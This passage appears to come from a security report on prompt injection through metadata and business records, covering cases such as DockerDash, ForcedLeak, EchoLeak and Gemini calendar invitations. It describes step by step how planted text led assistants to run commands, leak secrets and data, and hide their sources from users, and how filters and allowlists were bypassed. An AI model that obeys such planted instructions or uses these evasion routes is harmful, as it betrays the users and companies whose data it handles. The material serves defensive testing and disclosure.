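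Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, combine an approved list of actions with two filters. A set of fixed rules caught three of 20 planted texts, while NeMo Guardrails caught 18. The two that escaped NeMo Guardrails were an attempt to misuse a tool and an override that took control of the model. Because there were only 20 texts, the 95% interval for NeMo Guardrails' catch rate is wide, from about 68% to 99%. Eight of the 20 were direct instructions to override the prompt, the type that gpt-4o-mini mostly resisted in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Gazani and colleagues do not say how many of the 20 would have worked with no filter, so it is hard to tell how much the filters added.

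The two designs are not independent either. Koutidis and Kekatos, of the security company Clone Systems, are authors of both papers.

Gazani's list of approved actions has to include "none" because most alerts need no response. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden would want the model to choose "none". Limits on actions keep a model from doing too much, but it can still fail to respond to an attack. Breitinger and colleagues make a similar point about forensic work, where restricted permissions protect the examiner's computer but don't prevent the examiner from reaching a wrong conclusion.

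A tired user may well bypass human approval if the software allows it. Breitinger and colleagues used software that asked before each tool call but also let the examiner allow every tool with a single click. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes approval and fixed policy checks for agents but does not test them against a real model.

In Canale's design, any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more goes straight to an analyst. The model can close a lower-risk alert without taking action only if it states at least 90% confidence. The risk rule does not depend on anything the model writes, but the confidence rule is weaker because the models Canale trained for the task stated 90% confidence in every answer.

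In three simulated runs, the system detected 127 attacks. Analysts received 102 regardless of what the model concluded, and Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25. The attacker with cover stories targeted seven of those 25 but failed to hide any, partly because most attacks had set off more than one alert and the attacker could not write to every alert. In three new runs, however, Gemini 4 hid four attacks without any planted text. A security team can adopt the risk rule without Canale's software by sending its most serious alerts to a person before an assistant summarises them.

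## Docker image labels and pull request text: instructions carried in metadata

Metadata is text that describes an object, such as a file name, a document title or a label on a software package. The User-Agent header in the Gemini Cloud Assist attack was also metadata, although it reached the assistant through a log. Whoever supplies an object usually writes its metadata, and reviewers often skip that text because it doesn't affect how the object works. An engineer might confirm who published a software package, scan its code for known flaws and run it without reading the labels. An AI assistant is likely to read them as soon as someone asks it what the package is for.

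### A Docker label that became a command

A Docker image bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Developers share images through public registries, so an image may come from a stranger. An image's creator can add labels, which normally hold details such as a version number or the maintainer's name. Docker also makes an AI assistant, Ask Gordon, which people can use in Docker Desktop, a graphical application, or through the command-line interface (CLI).

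In February 2026, Noma Security, which later announced GrafanaGhost, disclosed a flaw in Gordon that it called DockerDash. The Hacker News (2026) and ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, describe an attack with these steps:

1. An attacker writes an instruction in an image's label and publishes the image.
2. A user asks Gordon about the image.
3. Gordon reads the label and interprets the text as a task.
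4. Gordon sends a request to the MCP Gateway, the software that connects it to its tools.
5. The tools carry out the request with the user's privileges.

According to SecurityWeek, Noma found that Gordon treated all image metadata as safe background information, and that the gateway treated Gordon's requests as if the user had authorised them. The user had only asked a question about an image, but the gateway could not detect that the resulting request came from a label written by a stranger. Rovo had a similar fault with links.

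The damage depended on where Gordon was running. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* reports that an attacker could run commands of their choice through the CLI and in cloud environments. In Docker Desktop, Gordon had read-only permissions, so the attacker could only steal data, such as configurations and internal network details. A team that tested Gordon only in Docker Desktop would have found the data leak but missed the more serious risk of command execution.

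Docker fixed both versions of the attack in Docker Desktop 4.50.0, released in November 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Gordon now blocks theft through "image tag injection" and asks the user to confirm before it runs any MCP tool. "Image" here probably refers to pictures loaded from a web address, as in the heating-firm example, rather than to Docker images. The fix protects only computers that have the update, so security teams should check developers' machines for older versions.

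Neither change keeps the label out of the prompt, so Gordon might still repeat a false claim from it, such as that Docker has checked the image for flaws.

The confirmation step also works only if people see each request. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by Ox Security in which a Claude Code user gave a malicious MCP server "always-allow" permission to read a harmless file. The server then obtained a sensitive file without another permission prompt. Anthropic responded that this is the documented behaviour. Ox used Haiku 3.5, an old and small model, but the result seems to depend more on the permission setting than on the model. A tester can check whether one approval in Gordon also covers later, different requests.

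Docker 4.50.0 also fixed a flaw that another company, Pillar Security, had found in Gordon, in which the instruction was in a repository's metadata. SC Media reports that a request to "describe this repo" could lead Gordon to collect API keys, build IDs and internal network information within seconds. Gordon therefore read at least two kinds of descriptive field, so a test of image labels alone would have missed this flaw.

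Gordon has since gained a memory feature, added in April, that lets it recall preferences and context across sessions, according to Docker's release notes (2026). Chu warns that a crafted document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. It is unclear whether a label could do this to Gordon, so a tester who plants a canary in a label should also look for it in a new session.

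Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which covers a Noma white paper, makes DockerDash sound like a real attack. It lists DockerDash among dangerous combinations "seen in the wild" and says that an attacker published the poisoned image. The Hacker News had earlier described it as a flaw that researchers found and that someone could exploit.

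### Pull requests that a bot reads first

A pull request proposes a change to the code in a repository. It has a title and a description, and almost anyone with a GitHub account can submit one to a public project. Many projects run automated workflows when a pull request arrives, and some include a coding agent that reviews or sorts it. The workflow may hold API keys and GitHub tokens, which can give the agent far more authority than the person who wrote the description.

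Elad Meged of Novee Security tested such workflows at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using each vendor's own repository and default configuration. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a typical sequence. Someone opens a pull request with a tidy bug report in the description. A bot takes several commands from the report, gets approval for them and posts the output in the discussion. When the project's maintainer reads the exchange the next morning, any secret in it is already public.

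Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, and SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* instead describe text planted in a GitHub issue, a bug report or request filed with a project. An issue is a record in its own right, so it is closer to back-end data than to metadata. Outsiders can write both issues and metadata, and a test should cover both.

Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism". He found the flaws in the harness, the ordinary software around the model that approves commands, opens files and publishes output. Vendors can fix this software, although the results at Anthropic suggest it may take several attempts.

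### Three rounds with Claude Code

*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes how Meged broke Claude Code's GitHub workflow three times, each time after Anthropic had patched the previous flaw. At first, the harness put each command through 23 security checks. The checks accepted one option as harmless text, but when the command ran, the software interpreted that option as the location of a program to start, which let Meged run any code he liked.

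After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command shell, Meged used commands for reading files, which the harness approved automatically. Reading a file changes nothing on the computer, but it can leak a secret if the workflow publishes what the agent read.

In the last round, he had the agent send requests to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The requests changed public download counters, and he recovered the secret from the counts. The agent never had to contact a server he controlled or post a comment. A rule that blocks unfamiliar addresses would probably not have helped, since many AI developers need Hugging Face.

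Underhill reports that Anthropic eventually assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-54316. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) adds that it is hard to exploit because the attacker must also misuse an outside service. That description fits the Hugging Face method.

Each of Anthropic's fixes closed the hole Meged had reported, and he did not consider them careless, but he also learned from each one where to look next. Anthropic paid him in every round, although paying a bounty for each bug can leave the bugs' common cause in place. A customer who repeated the first attack after the first patch would have seen it fail, even though the agent could still leak secrets by reading files.

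Microsoft (2026) reported a related flaw in the same product in June. Claude Code's GitHub workflow could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but this protection did not cover the agent's file-reading tool. Descriptions, issues and comments could all carry the injected instruction. This flaw may overlap with Meged's second finding, and it suggests that others could also have spotted the weakness.

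A pull request title can hold enough text for an attack. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University put an instruction in one, and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review then posted its own API key as a comment. The same instruction worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The researchers didn't need a server to collect the key because they could read it in the comment.

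### Gemini CLI and Codex

Meged used the security settings that Google recommended for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, in workflows that handle untrusted text. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), explains why those settings could fail. A project could restrict the agent to a short list of safe commands, but in a mode that runs tools without asking for approval, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, so permission to run one harmless command allowed it to run any command. In automated workflows, Gemini CLI also trusted the settings files in the folder it was reviewing, which an outsider could have supplied in a pull request.

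Witts describes another flaw in how Google protected secrets. Gemini CLI removed them from the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. According to Mynavi News, a stolen token could have let an attacker alter Gemini CLI's main repository and so reach the organisations that install it. None of these accounts reports that Meged did this.

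Google gave the flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0 and fixed them in Gemini CLI version 0.39.1. It credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security in its April 2026 advisory. Automated workflows must now declare a folder trusted before Gemini CLI loads the folder's settings. Google tells teams that handle untrusted submissions to harden the workflow before declaring the folder trusted. But a team whose workflow stops working after the update could add the declaration without the hardening, which would restore the automatic trust. A tester should look for that declaration and for workflows that specify an older version of Gemini CLI.

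At OpenAI, the flaw was in a workflow that ran Codex, its coding agent, twice in the same workspace to find duplicate issues. On the first run, an attacker could get instructions written into AGENTS.md, a file Codex reads for standing instructions. The second run had greater privileges and loaded the file as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs.

Witts writes that the vendors have patched every flaw, but Underhill warns that other companies with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Underhill's account is more accurate for Codex, because OpenAI's changes to its own repository do not fix customers' own workflows.

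Witts also says in his introduction that the researchers stole secrets from all three vendors' repositories. But his account of OpenAI's Codex describes only planted instructions, and Underhill lists stolen credentials for Anthropic and Google but not for OpenAI.

Novee found configurations resembling the vulnerable ones in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media, but this is not a count of successful attacks. Novee has a commercial interest in the subject, since Meged builds AI agents for penetration testing there, but Google's advisory and Anthropic's payments are good evidence that the main flaws were real.

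### Tool descriptions

An agent that uses MCP receives a server's tool descriptions when it connects. CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* explains that this text can act as an instruction as soon as the agent discovers the tool. A malicious description can therefore do harm even if the agent never uses its tool. CYFIRMA adds that an agent holds the combined permissions of all its connections, so a description from a weather service could influence how the agent uses the company's email.

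A person may approve a server after seeing little more than its name. Even a careful review can go out of date because, according to Noma in Help Net Security's summary, some agents fetch the newest version of a server every time they load, so its description can change after approval. Noma contrasts this with Skills, files of written instructions that usually change only when someone updates them by hand.

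A server can also change owners. Ox Security studied 15,465 MCP servers in three public registries and found that over 2% of their 5,095 hostnames no longer led anywhere. Some of those names were for sale, and a buyer could impersonate the old server and send its remaining users new descriptions. Since April, Docker Desktop has warned users when a server comes from the community and Docker has not verified it, but users still need to read the descriptions themselves.

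Ox's *Plug and Pray* report gives some idea of how attackers use this channel. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, agent skills and packages from two software registries. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious.

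The 22% is a share of the MCP servers Ox flagged, not of all MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many Ox flagged, so the share among all servers is unknown. If Ox had flagged one server in 50, for instance, the servers with these attacks would make up 0.44% of the total.

Of the flagged servers, 16% ran code during installation or loading. None of the flagged skills did, but 26% contained planted instructions. A scanner that looks only for malicious code could therefore miss many of these components.

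Ox also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. If so, watching for suspicious changes would catch at most 18%. About two-thirds ran on the publisher's own computers, where customers cannot inspect the code. Customers can still read the descriptions, because the server has to send them to the agent, and save a copy to compare with later versions.

### Tracing a field into the prompt

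A tester needs to know whether the text of each descriptive field enters the prompt unchanged. Putting a different canary string in each field can help show this.

| Field | Who may write it | Ordinary trigger | Harmless check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image label | The image's creator | Someone asks what the image does | Build a test image with a canary in its label, then ask in both the CLI and the desktop app |
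| Pull request title or description | Anyone who can propose a change | A new request starts a workflow | Submit a request to a private copy of the repository and read everything the workflow produces |
| File name | Whoever created or renamed the file | Someone asks for a summary of a folder | Put the canary in the name of an otherwise empty file |
| Tool description | The server's publisher | The agent connects to the server | Run a test server with a canary in the description of a tool the task does not need |

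A team that runs its own integration can record the finished prompt and search it for the canary. With a vendor's product, the tester usually sees only the answer. A canary missing from the answer proves little, because the model may have read the field without mentioning it. It helps to ask about the field directly, to find out whether the assistant can read it, before asking the ordinary question.

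Canaries at the start, middle and end of a field show whether the software shortens the text. Punctuation between them shows whether it removes formatting that an attacker could use to imitate a heading or the end of a record. If the assistant doesn't need a field, the simplest fix is to leave it out of the prompt.

Meged also advises teams to trace the agent's output, and any file it can change, to each later stage that has different privileges. In a workflow like OpenAI's, the tester would plant a canary in an issue, let the first run finish, and search AGENTS.md for it before the second run begins.

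## Salesforce, Microsoft 365 and Google Calendar: instructions stored in business records

Outsiders can write to a company's customer database, mailboxes and calendars. An enquiry form on a website adds a record to the database, anyone who knows an employee's address can send them an email, and a meeting invitation can put an event in a stranger's calendar. Employees still tend to treat all three as internal because they need a company login to read them.

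A sales system usually shows an outsider's enquiry in the same layout as a record that an employee typed. An employee who opens the enquiry will probably realise that an outsider wrote it, but an assistant that fetches fifty records at once may receive it as another entry in a list.

Business records also last much longer than a chat. Text that an outsider submits can sit in a database for a day or a year until someone asks a question that retrieves it. In 2025 and early 2026, security researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind on Salesforce, Microsoft 365 and Google Calendar.

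### Support cases that rewrote customers' email addresses

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Its assistant, Einstein, looks up those records for employees and can change them if an administrator has added that ability. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes how an outsider could get text to Einstein through two Salesforce features that turn a customer's email or web form into a support request, or "case". Companies often leave the web form open to the public, so the sender needs no account.

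Most agents read the results of a database search before deciding what to do next. Einstein was better protected because it displayed the results on the employee's screen with ordinary code, and no model read them at that point. Zenity believes Salesforce deliberately sacrificed convenience for security.

The protection lasted for only one turn. The results stayed in the conversation so that the employee could ask about them, and the model read them when it answered the next question. Zenity's attack relied on that second question:

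1. The attacker submits four support requests with instructions in their subject lines.
2. An employee asks Einstein for the open cases. Einstein shows the first three on screen, but the planted cases further down the list also enter the conversation.
3. The employee asks what the first case is about.
4. The model reads the planted subject lines and follows them. It looks up the company's contacts and runs the "Update Customer Contact" action on each one.
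5. Every customer's email address in the database is now wrong.

The attacker had to split the instruction across four cases because the search results included only one free-text field, the subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters. A field too short for a whole attack can therefore still be dangerous if the assistant retrieves several records together.

Zenity first ran a harmless test by planting a case that gave Einstein a false name for the user, which Einstein later repeated. Another planted case made Einstein give a false list of customer accounts without searching the database. Neither test required Einstein to have permission to change records, so a read-only Einstein could also have given false answers. The attack that rewrote addresses worked only if an administrator had added the update action, which is not there by default. Zenity thinks many companies are likely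 to add such actions but gives no count.

Accounts of the demonstration differ. In Zenity's post, every contact ends up with the same email address, which destroys the data. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* covers the version Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. There, Einstein replaced each address with one on the attacker's domain and kept the original as an encoded alias, so the attacker could tell whom each message was for. The company's staff would then leak information whenever they emailed a customer. In The Decoder's account, a single question triggers the attack. Zenity's post describes two, so a tester who stopped after one would have missed the flaw in that version.

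SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found hundreds of Salesforce set-ups with the kind of case automation the attack needs. Outsiders may be able to write to these set-ups, but the count does not show how many of the companies had also let Einstein update contacts.

### When Salesforce fixed it

According to The Decoder, Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the vulnerability on 11 July 2025. In an undated post, Zenity says that the attack still works and that Salesforce would not give a timeline for a fix. Both statements could be true at different times, but a customer who read both could not tell whether Einstein was safe.

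On 14 August 2025, Salesforce began requiring a person to confirm each use of "UpdateCustomerContact", the action in Zenity's attack. Its *Security Advisories* page gives prompt injection as the reason. On 25 August, Salesforce extended the requirement to eight more actions, including password resets and order cancellations. The entries there describe the change as proactive and do not mention Zenity. They also don't show that the July fix had failed, since a second safeguard would be sensible anyway.

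Confirmation should work fairly well against this attack, because an employee who has asked what a case is about would not expect a request to change a customer's address. Confirmation is less effective against attacks like Tenet's Sentry attack, where the developer had asked for a fix. However, Salesforce's change covers only its standard actions. Salesforce advises customers to require confirmation for sensitive actions they have built themselves, so each customer has to check those.

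### ForcedLeak, an enquiry that asked for other people's addresses

Noma Security reported another Salesforce flaw, ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025, while the Einstein changes were under way. It affected companies that used Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, with the Web-to-Lead feature turned on. When someone fills in an enquiry form, for example at a trade show, Web-to-Lead adds them to the database as a "lead", or possible customer. Noma gave the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

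*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum repost of Noma's full account. Noma chose the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters, because it judged the name, company and email fields too short. It filled this field with a list of questions. The first ones were harmless, but a later one asked for the email addresses of all the leads, and the last item asked for a picture whose web address contained the answer.

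An employee then asked the agent to check this lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email reply. The agent looked up the addresses and added the picture, and the request for the picture sent the addresses to Noma's server. The Hacker News (2025) reports the same sequence.

Noma wrote both the employee's request and the attacker's text, and describes the request as optimised. An employee could plausibly ask an agent to answer a lead's questions, but this wording was an instruction to act on whatever the lead had written. A request for a summary might have worked less often, but Noma does not report trying one and gives no success rate for any wording.

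Noma also claims more than its test showed. It retrieved the email addresses of leads, but lists sales plans, internal communications and years of customer history among the data at risk. An agent with access to those records might have disclosed them too, but each would need its own test. Noma also considered it a weakness that the agent answered a general question about mixing colours. Restricting the agent to sales topics would not have stopped this theft, because a question about leads is a sales topic.

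### An expired domain on the approved list

Salesforce's pages already gave the browser a list of approved domains, and the browser would refuse to load pictures from anywhere else. One domain on the list, with a name like one of Salesforce's own, had expired. Noma bought it for $5, and the browser then treated Noma's server as approved. Noma considers this step essential because without it the addresses could not have been sent out.

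Salesforce took back control of the expired domain and, from 8 September 2025, six weeks after the report, checked the links and images that agents produce against a list of trusted addresses. In an alert that The Hacker News quotes, Salesforce describes the check as a second line of defence for when a prompt injection has already succeeded. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes a Salesforce spokesperson as saying that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". Salesforce's advisories page has no entry for September 2025, so a team that followed only that page would have missed the change.

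According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the Trusted URLs list includes Salesforce's standard addresses by default, and an administrator must add any other domain that an agent needs. An entry can cover every address under a domain, and it applies to the customer's whole Salesforce site as well as its agents. An administrator could therefore approve far more than one agent needs.

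A stricter list would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the expired domain was on the approved list. Someone has to check regularly that the company, or a supplier it trusts, still owns each domain. Large shared services are also a problem, because outsiders can use them too. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the instructions for a newer product that removes links by default, uses Google Docs as its example of an address to approve, but anyone can open a Google account. Meged's use of Hugging Face download counters against Claude Code shows that an attacker can send a secret out through a reputable site.

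Neither repair changed what a stranger could write in the form or what the agent would read. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that another company, Capsule Security, also used a public lead form to make Agentforce leak data. Capsule did the same to agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, through forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Salesforce and Microsoft have patched these flaws too. If Capsule tested Agentforce after September 2025, the list of trusted addresses had not blocked every way of sending data out.

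### EchoLeak, an email that Copilot retrieved later

An attacker needs even less to reach a mailbox, since most employees accept email from anyone. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Ravia's team at Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found in January 2025. An outsider sent an employee one email with no attachment or malware. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email, instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential material in the address of an image. The employee's browser sent the material out when it loaded the image.

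Getting Copilot to retrieve the email was a separate problem, because a mailbox may hold thousands of messages and Copilot uses only a few for each answer. Many such systems search by meaning. They convert the question and each passage of text into long lists of numbers, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email about one subject would turn up only for questions on that subject.

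Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email that covered several ordinary workplace topics. A search system usually splits long text into passages and indexes each one separately, so one email could match many questions. Ravia did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but reports that it retrieved the email for questions on various topics. He does not say how many questions he tried or how many succeeded.

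The attack also had to get past several safeguards.

| Microsoft's safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It did not recognise every format in which a link can appear |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load pictures | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
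| Source references in Copilot's answers | The email asked the recipient not to refer to it, and Copilot complied |

The second and third failures were ordinary software errors. The classifier's task is harder because business emails routinely contain instructions. An email that asks a colleague to collect some project files is normal, and only its effect on Copilot makes it an attack. Shah found the same weakness in commercial filters that scanned logs containing planted commands.

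Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, meaning the chat so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved and details such as the user's name. That is less than everything the employee can open. If the employee had asked about holiday rules, for example, the attacker might have received little else. Reddy and Gujral (2025) go further in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, and write that an outsider could make Copilot retrieve internal data. They rely on Aim Labs' account and report no second test, so Ravia's narrower description is safer.

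Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" and says it did not depend on specific behaviour by the user. The employee did have to use Copilot, as Reddy and Gujral make clear, but almost any work question might have triggered the attack. Ravia believes that no setting available to an administrator would have prevented it. A company could avoid ForcedLeak by closing its public form, but few companies could stop accepting email.

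Microsoft began fixing EchoLeak by April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May. It published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs published. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content. They also recommend putting markers around outside text and telling the model never to follow instructions in it, which they believe could have blocked EchoLeak. Such markers gave uneven protection in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

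A firmer rule would bar Copilot from using outside email and internal files in the same answer. Copilot would then have nothing confidential to leak if it followed an instruction in an outsider's email. But employees often want both at once, for example when they ask whether a supplier's quote fits the project budget, so the rule would remove some of Copilot's most useful answers.

### A calendar invitation that copied private meetings

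In January 2026 the security company Miggo described an attack on Gemini that needed no link or picture. Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's calendar events to answer questions about their schedule. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, as saying that anyone who can influence those fields can plant instructions in them.

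According to Android Authority, Miggo sent an invitation with instructions in its description, which had no effect until the user asked Gemini something like "Am I free on Saturday?" Gemini then read every event it needed for the answer, including Miggo's. It summarised the user's meetings for a particular day and put the summary in the description of a new event, but told the user only that the time was free.

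SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attack bypassed Calendar's privacy controls. Gemini could read the private meetings because it was answering the calendar's owner, who is allowed to see them. It then copied their details into a new event, where access depended on that event's settings rather than those of the original meetings.

It is less clear who could read the new event's description. According to Dataconomy (2026), it was visible to the event's participants in many enterprise configurations. Android Authority says only that the attacker could see it. Neither explains whether Gemini invited the attacker to the event or whether the company's sharing settings exposed it. This matters because many companies let colleagues see each other's calendars but show outsiders only free and busy times. In such a company, the sharing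 settings might expose the stolen details to a colleague but not to a stranger.

Google already used a separate model to look for malicious instructions, but TechBriefly (2026) reports that it missed Miggo's text because the instructions appeared safe. Each was something a user might well ask for. According to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, Gemini can create, change and cancel events on request. A filter that judges instructions one at a time would find nothing wrong with a meeting summary or a new event, but the harm came from combining the two at a stranger's request.

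Another company, SafeBreach, had already used a calendar invitation against Gemini in August 2025 to leak a user's data, according to TechBriefly. Google confirmed Miggo's finding, according to CyberInsider, and had put mitigations in place by 19 January, when SiliconANGLE published *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Neither article describes the mitigations, so a customer cannot tell whether Google changed what Gemini reads, what it will write or only what its filter detects.

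### How long planted text can wait

All four attacks had to wait for an employee to ask a question, but an agent that handles incoming messages by itself removes that delay. Zenity built a copy of a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio and connected it to a test Salesforce database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the agent gave out whole customer records without a person checking its actions. According to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the researchers emailed the agent and received the data. Microsoft says the injection no longer works.

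| Case | Delay after planting | Trigger | Authority | Outbound path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein cases | Until an employee lists cases and asks a further question | "What is the first case about?" | Read cases and contacts; change contacts if an administrator allows it | The company's later emails to the altered addresses |
| ForcedLeak | Until an employee has the agent handle the lead | A request to answer the lead's questions | Read lead records | A picture from an expired but approved domain |
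| EchoLeak | Until a question matches part of the email | Almost any work question | Read what the employee can read | A picture, through an approved Microsoft service |
| Calendar invitation | Until the user asks about their schedule | "Am I free on Saturday?" | Read the calendar and create events | The description of a new event |
| Copilot Studio test agent | None to speak of | The arrival of the email | Read customer records and send email | A reply to the attacker |

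The delay makes an attack less certain, because an employee may never ask the question that triggers it. It also makes the attack harder to trace. If an employee's question triggers a theft in June, the instruction may have arrived in a form submission the previous autumn, and an investigator who reads only the records from the day of the theft will not find it. Instructions can also remain in Sentry errors and firewall logs until a question triggers them, but companies often delete logs after a few months and keep customer records for years.

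A new filter on the form does not remove text already in the database, so Noma advised Agentforce customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions as well as check new ones. A planted case that had no effect while Einstein could only read records would become a threat once an administrator added the update action. Teams therefore need to repeat their tests when an assistant gains a new ability, even if the database and the form have not changed.

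The text planted in Zenity's attack could also take effect later in the conversation, and it still worked five turns after the employee had listed the cases. A test record with only the final question and answer would omit the cause of Einstein's behaviour, because the instruction came in with the earlier search.

### Writing a record can send data out

Simon Willison describes ForcedLeak as a classic case of his "lethal trifecta", which includes the ability to communicate externally. He argues that this ability is generally the easiest of the three elements to remove. He is probably right about pictures and links, since few employees would miss pictures from unknown websites in an assistant's answers.

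Leaks through records that the assistant writes are harder to block. In Miggo's attack, the assistant put the stolen data in a calendar event, and an assistant that could not create events would lose one of its main functions. A list of trusted web addresses would not help either, because the event never left Google Calendar, and the attacker could read it there by opening their own view of it.

Many business tools have fields that outsiders or less privileged colleagues can read, and an assistant that can write to one of them can send data out even if it has no internet access. Examples include comments on a support case that the customer can see, documents shared with a supplier, and public discussions of code. Claude Code Security Review leaked its API key in a public code discussion. Under Salesforce's change of 25 August 2025, a person must approve a comment before the assistant adds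 it to a case. The approval is useful only if the screen shows the full text of the comment and who can read it.

Ordinary software could also limit what the assistant writes. It could make every event the assistant creates private until the user shares it, or give a new record the strictest privacy setting of any record the assistant has just read. It could also block all writing when the user only asks for information. "Am I free on Saturday?" does not require a new event, and software that ruled out new events before Gemini read the calendar would have stopped Miggo's attack. This last rule is sometimes hard to apply, because a request such as "sort out my Saturday" may or may not require new events.

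To test this path, a security team can put a canary in a private meeting on a test account and send that account an invitation from an outside address. The invitation contains an instruction to put the canary in a new event. After someone asks the assistant about the day's schedule, the tester signs in to the outside account and looks for the canary there, then repeats the check from a colleague's account. Checking only the assistant's answer would miss a leak like Gemini's, where the reply to the user was harmless.

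### Whether anyone has used these attacks

None of these accounts reports a real attack on a company by any of the four methods. The firmest statement is about EchoLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Microsoft had the best chance of finding out because it runs Copilot's servers. Reports on ForcedLeak and the calendar flaw describe what an attacker could have done, but include no comparable statement from Salesforce or Google about what they found in their records.

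Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that EchoLeak was exploited in the wild. They call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes no exploitation beyond Capsule's own research, although it claims that the flaws Capsule found were "exploited in practice". The OECD marks that text as AI-generated.

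Criminals stole data from Salesforce customers in 2025. TechNadu mentions an FBI alert about two groups, and according to Salesforce's advisories, the company cut off Drift, an outside company's app, in August after a security incident. Neither source connects these thefts with Agentforce or prompt injection, so neither is evidence that criminals used ForcedLeak.

The lack of reports is only modestly reassuring, because these attacks leave few signs. Copilot did not mention the email that influenced its answer, and an image request looks like normal browser traffic. A company that searches its old records may find crude attempts, but a message like Aim Labs' would be hard to tell from ordinary business email.

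## Making an inventory of AI integrations and what they read

Image labels, support-case subjects and calendar descriptions have carried instructions to AI assistants, yet few companies would consider them part of an AI system. A security team can only test a field if it knows an assistant reads it, so the work starts with an inventory.

### Why a list of products is not enough

Many companies already keep a list of approved AI products. Atlassian Rovo and Docker's Ask Gordon would each take up one line on such a list, even though Rovo accepted text from links, uploaded files and connected apps, and Ask Gordon could run commands in one version but only read data in another.

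An inventory is more useful if each entry covers one integration, meaning one assistant or agent in one set-up, with its inputs, authority and outbound paths. A sales team and a nightly job that use the same product through different accounts need separate entries. Each input also needs its own record, because different people can write to different inputs.

*AI Security*, a service page by the security testing firm SRLabs, shows why an integration's permissions deserve careful checking. Its example is a ticket assistant that needs access only to the ticket a user has opened and to public help articles. The assistant's account can also read every other ticket and the internal wiki, call the system that manages users, and use a login token that works outside the app. SRLabs invented the example based on the kinds of problems it finds, so it is not a measurement. But an inventory copied from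 the assistant's design document would list only two of the six permissions an attacker could use.

The inventory should include agents that only employees use. The UK government's *AI Insights Prompt Risks* warns that internal systems are open to attack if they communicate with generative AI "for almost any reason". SRLabs also includes coding assistants on developers' computers and agents that build and test software, which often hold credentials.

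### Finding the integrations

No single method finds every integration, so a team has to combine several.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App consents and access grants | Outside AI apps that employees have allowed to read their mail, files or calendars | Built-in assistants that need no separate consent; tools that use a pasted key |
| Service accounts (logins for programs) | Agents and scripts with their own login, and what each can reach | Agents that use a person's account; the purpose of a vaguely named login |
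| MCP configuration files | Servers connected to agents on developers' computers and in code repositories | Connections that someone made in a vendor's web settings |
| Code searches for model calls | AI features in the company's own software | Bought products, agents built without code, scripts kept outside the repositories |
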